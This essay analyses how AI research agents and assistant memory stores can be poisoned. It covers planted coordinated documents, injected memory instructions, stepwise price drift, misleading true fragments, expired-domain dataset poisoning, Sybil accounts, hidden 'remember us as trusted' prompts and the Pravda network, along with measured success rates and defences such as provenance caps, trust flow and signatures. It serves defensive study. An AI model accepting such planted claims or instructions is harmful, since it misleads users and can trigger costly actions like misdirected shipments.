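In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested planted documents on research agents, which split a question into parts, search for evidence on each and write a report. They scored each report by how much of it matched the planted story, giving more weight to claims that shape how readers see the subject. When planted documents competed with real web pages, isolated ones had little effect, but five that built on one another's conclusions raised the score to 26.4%. In the agent's own document store, where they had no competition, two or three were enough. The planted documents also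 influenced the agent's follow-up questions, so it looked for more of the same story. Reminding the agent of the original question at each step cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3% in a test on ten questions.

A single document can be enough to make a research agent adopt a false conclusion. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents documents supporting false conclusions that the agents never reached without them. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports when given one document and in 58.3% when given five. Some of the conclusions concerned methods or events that don't exist, which real web pages are unlikely to mention. Yet when five models, including the three that ran the agents, were asked to check each document with a web search, all five recognized it as misleading. The agents adopted the false conclusion more often when the document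 arrived just before they wrote the report (85.5% of reports) than when it arrived before the research began (40.5%).

An attacker can also pick a subject on which the store holds nothing. A strict coherence test would reject the attacker's claim because nothing in the store supports it, but it would also reject the first true claim about every new supplier. A test that only checks for contradictions would admit both.

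A fuller memory can offer some protection even if nothing in it contradicts the planted text. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions, not false claims, in five memory systems and tracked their effect on later tasks. Filling the memories with about 50 ordinary conversations beforehand weakened the attack in all five, because the planted text had to compete with more entries when the agent searched its memory. In Letta, the share of later tasks affected fell from about 15% to zero, but in Memora the instruction still took effect at least once in 45% of runs.

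A third approach is to move a belief in small steps. Suppose the store lists a part at €100 and rejects any new price more than 5% away from the stored one. It would reject €160, but ten messages, each raising the price by 5%, would bring it to €163, because the store compares each new price only with the last one it accepted. The assistant can prevent this by comparing new prices with the last one confirmed by an outside source, such as a paid invoice.

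An attacker may not need false statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies misleading stories built from true fragments. For example, an attacker could report that the supplier has leased space in Tallinn and that its Riga telephone is out of order, without mentioning that the lease is for storage and that a storm cut the line. The assistant might conclude that the plant has moved. Both reports would pass a coherence test, and checking them would improve the attacker's track record.

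### Borrowing or buying a good record

The best-known case of someone earning trust in order to abuse it is the attack on XZ Utils, a free data-compression program that many Linux systems use. From 2021, a contributor called Jia Tan submitted useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, pressed the volunteer maintainer to accept more help, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given its creators access to many servers. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it that March while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long.

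A track-record test slows this kind of attack, but it penalizes every discovered lie equally. Under the Beta formula, a new source needs nine correct notices to pass the 0.9 threshold for the freight booking. After the assistant discovers one lie, the source needs nine more to pass again, whether the lie cost the firm €100 or €100,000. If nobody discovers the lie, the attacker can tell another one immediately.

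An attacker can pass a source reliability test by taking over a name that people already trust, which can be quicker than earning that trust. Many training datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever downloads the dataset gets whatever is at those addresses that day. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker could buy domains on the list that had since expired, and so control a modest fraction of a dataset. The paper calls the trust that the buyer inherits "residual trust". A store that tracks reliability by web address would likewise give the new owner credit for the old owner's accuracy.

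An attacker can also get a reputable outlet to repeat a claim, as happened by accident when *Spiegel Online* repeated an invented first name from Wikipedia. The outlet's good record then counts in favour of a claim it never checked. Inside an agent, a summary or a trusted tool can make an unchecked claim look reliable in the same way.

A test that relies on appearances is even easier to fool, because an attacker can easily fake an impressive letterhead. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted Zhu and colleagues' false conclusions in 54% of reports when the documents were attributed to high-authority institutions, and in 8% when they were attributed to low-authority ones. Six other combinations of research software and language model adopted them in an average of 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like academic papers, and in 37.5% when they looked like social media posts.

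Some companies have tried to set their own trust ratings. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that carried hidden instructions for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Its researchers counted more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. A store should therefore never accept a source's own account of how reliable it is.

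### Fake identities

An attacker may also create many fake accounts, called Sybils, that vouch for one another. Cheng and Friedman's *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) showed that some reputation rules can never resist them. As Traupman explains the result, a rule is vulnerable if it is symmetric, meaning that each position keeps its score when the identities' names are swapped.

Suppose 50 accounts rate one another, and the logistics desk has the highest score. An attacker creates 50 fake accounts that rate one another in exactly the same pattern. A symmetric rule uses only the pattern of ratings, so it must give the logistics desk's fake counterpart the same score as the real desk. Truth-discovery programs that start every source with the same score have this weakness.

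A track record based on outside outcomes is harder to fake, since the attacker can't control whether a parcel arrives. But an attacker with enough accounts can get a perfect record by chance. If 512 accounts each make a different series of nine yes-or-no predictions, one of them will be right every time, and its estimated reliability will be 0.91. Counting only predictions with many possible answers, such as which of 50 towns a plant is in, makes this impractical.

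Rules that start from a trusted party can do better, and Cheng and Friedman showed that some resist fake identities. One approach treats trust like water flowing through pipes from the firm to each source, with each pipe as wide as one party's trust in the next. A source's score is the greatest flow that can reach it. Suppose the firm gives the logistics desk a trust of 10, and the desk gives a trust of 2 to a contact who is secretly the attacker. The attacker can create 1,000 accounts and vouch for all of them, but none can score above 2, because all their trust must pass through that one pipe. The assistant must also calculate the flow to the whole group together, because adding up the separate scores would give the fake accounts a total of 2,000.

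The attacker's main task is then to persuade a trusted party to vouch for one account, as Jia Tan did. An unknown but honest newcomer faces the same obstacle. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements for networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks. Traupman describes another option, making each new account cost something, which discourages large numbers of fakes but does not identify them.

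### The Pravda network

The most disputed real case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, counted up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, according to Pulse-Z. Yet one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Some researchers suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems to pick up in training or through web searches, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

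In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false story in about a third of their responses, identified it as disinformation in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates a month later. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring method, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation as having repeated it.

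The researchers also offered another explanation, which is that Pravda sites are cited when reputable sources have written little about a subject, leaving what is called a data void. In the study, 34 of the 320 answers to narrow questions (about 11%) cited Pravda sites, compared with none of the 96 answers to broad questions. The narrow questions covered subjects such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia.

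The lower rate is probably closer to what ordinary users would see, although 13 prompts on a single day are too few for a reliable estimate. Under either explanation, an admission rule has the same weakness. A data void is a subject on which the store has nothing to contradict a false claim, so the claim can get in whether or not anyone published it to influence AI. Data voids occur on narrow subjects, such as the address of one supplier's plant.

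The network's claims have also reached better-known sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Pravda links on Wikipedia and in the notes X users add to posts. It also found Pravda content in ChatGPT and Gemini answers that did not mention the network's links to Russia. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) reported in October that chatbots were still drawing on Russian state media. All these tests are from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced most of the chatbots.

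### Limiting what one source can do

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* tests one defence against untrusted sources, a provenance cap that gives each report the lower of two reliability scores, one for how confident it sounds and one for its channel. False reports scored 0.96 on confident wording alone. With the channel's score set at 0.2, the cap held their overall score to 0.2, and even 50 of them could not overturn a belief based on four trusted reports. Under three other rules, ten or fewer false reports overturned the belief.

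The cap limits the weight of each report but not their combined weight. For a question with two possible answers, a report with reliability *r* multiplies the odds of its claim by *r*/(1 − *r*). A report at 0.5 has no effect, and one at 0.2 counts against its own claim. At 0.6, each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so 50 of them multiply the odds by more than 600 million. In the paper, the cap failed once the channel's score rose above about 0.55. The cap also blocks true corrections. When corrections came through a channel with a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

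A limit on the channel's total influence would avoid both problems. Suppose all the messages from unknown websites together can multiply the odds of a claim by at most four. If the assistant gives the move to Tallinn a 10% chance, these messages could raise it to at most 31%, whether they come from one website or 50. At 31%, the assistant would ask the supplier before shipping the goods.

Karunanidhi found a similar problem with a memory that ranks search results by their similarity to the question, plus a bonus for those from trusted channels. At the standard setting, the bonus could make up for a similarity gap of 0.175, but the false entries had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence made no measurable difference. A larger bonus raised accuracy from 30% to 47.5%. But when the true answers came through an untrusted channel, it pushed all of them out of the results, and accuracy fell from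 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of results that can come from untrusted channels, but has not tested this.

Any limit based on a claim's origin fails if the system loses track of that origin. In the provenance-cap experiment, false reports that came through a trusted tool succeeded every time. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) lists three ways this happens: the agent summarizes an untrusted text in its own words, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted copies look like agreement. Louck's system records each claim's origin when it arrives and treats anything derived from an untrusted text as untrusted. Such a claim cannot trigger a payment or other serious action unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. In tests with eight models, up to 68% of attacks that disguised a claim's origin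 succeeded against existing defences, and none succeeded against this one. However, untrusted claims can still influence ordinary answers, and the system depends on the origin labels being correct.

Signed provenance makes those labels harder to forge. The sender attaches a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so an attacker who imitates the logistics desk's email address cannot sign as the desk. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), taking provenance into account cut the success rate of planted memories from about 80% to zero, but attackers who forged the label still succeeded some of the time. A signature would also expose the new owner of an expired domain, as long as the store had kept the old owner's key.

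A signature proves who sent a claim, but *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) notes that it does not establish that the sender is honest, accurate or independent of other sources. Jia Tan was authorized to publish XZ Utils, so a genuine signature from Jia Tan would not have revealed the backdoor.

### The price of a lie

An attacker's costs depend on the admission rule. Suppose that writing a supporting document or repeating a known fact costs the attacker €1, and writing a new notice that is true and useful costs €50, because the attacker has to find something out first. Suppose also that the coherence test requires three supporting documents, and the source test requires a reliability score above 0.9.

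| Admission rule | What the thief needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence test alone | Three supporting documents | €3 |
| Source test alone | Nine true notices | €450 |
| Passing either test is enough | Three supporting documents | €3 |
| The claim must pass both tests | Nine true notices and three documents | €453 |
| Both tests, but sources earn trust by agreeing with the store | Four known facts and three documents | €7 |
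| Two independent sources, each with a good record | Eighteen true notices | €900 |

Beating both tests costs a thief only €3 more than beating the source test alone, because a thief with a good track record can also send the supporting documents. The coherence test is more useful against someone who takes over the logistics desk's mailbox for a day. That thief gets the desk's track record without earning it, but may not know enough about the firm to make the lie consistent with what the store already holds.

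Attackers can easily exploit the fifth rule because it uses expectation-based updating. Under Bovens and Hartmann's formula, a source can raise its trust score from 0.60 to 0.94 by repeating four facts that the assistant already considers 90% likely. The source then has the same score as the logistics desk, despite having told the assistant almost nothing new. A record based on outside outcomes avoids this problem only if it gives little credit for facts that anyone could have copied.

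Even €900 is a good investment if the stolen goods are worth €9,000. The firm could require longer records for more valuable shipments, but few honest sources would qualify. Calling the supplier on a number the firm already had costs €100 in the earlier example, and the thief would then also have to control the supplier's telephone.
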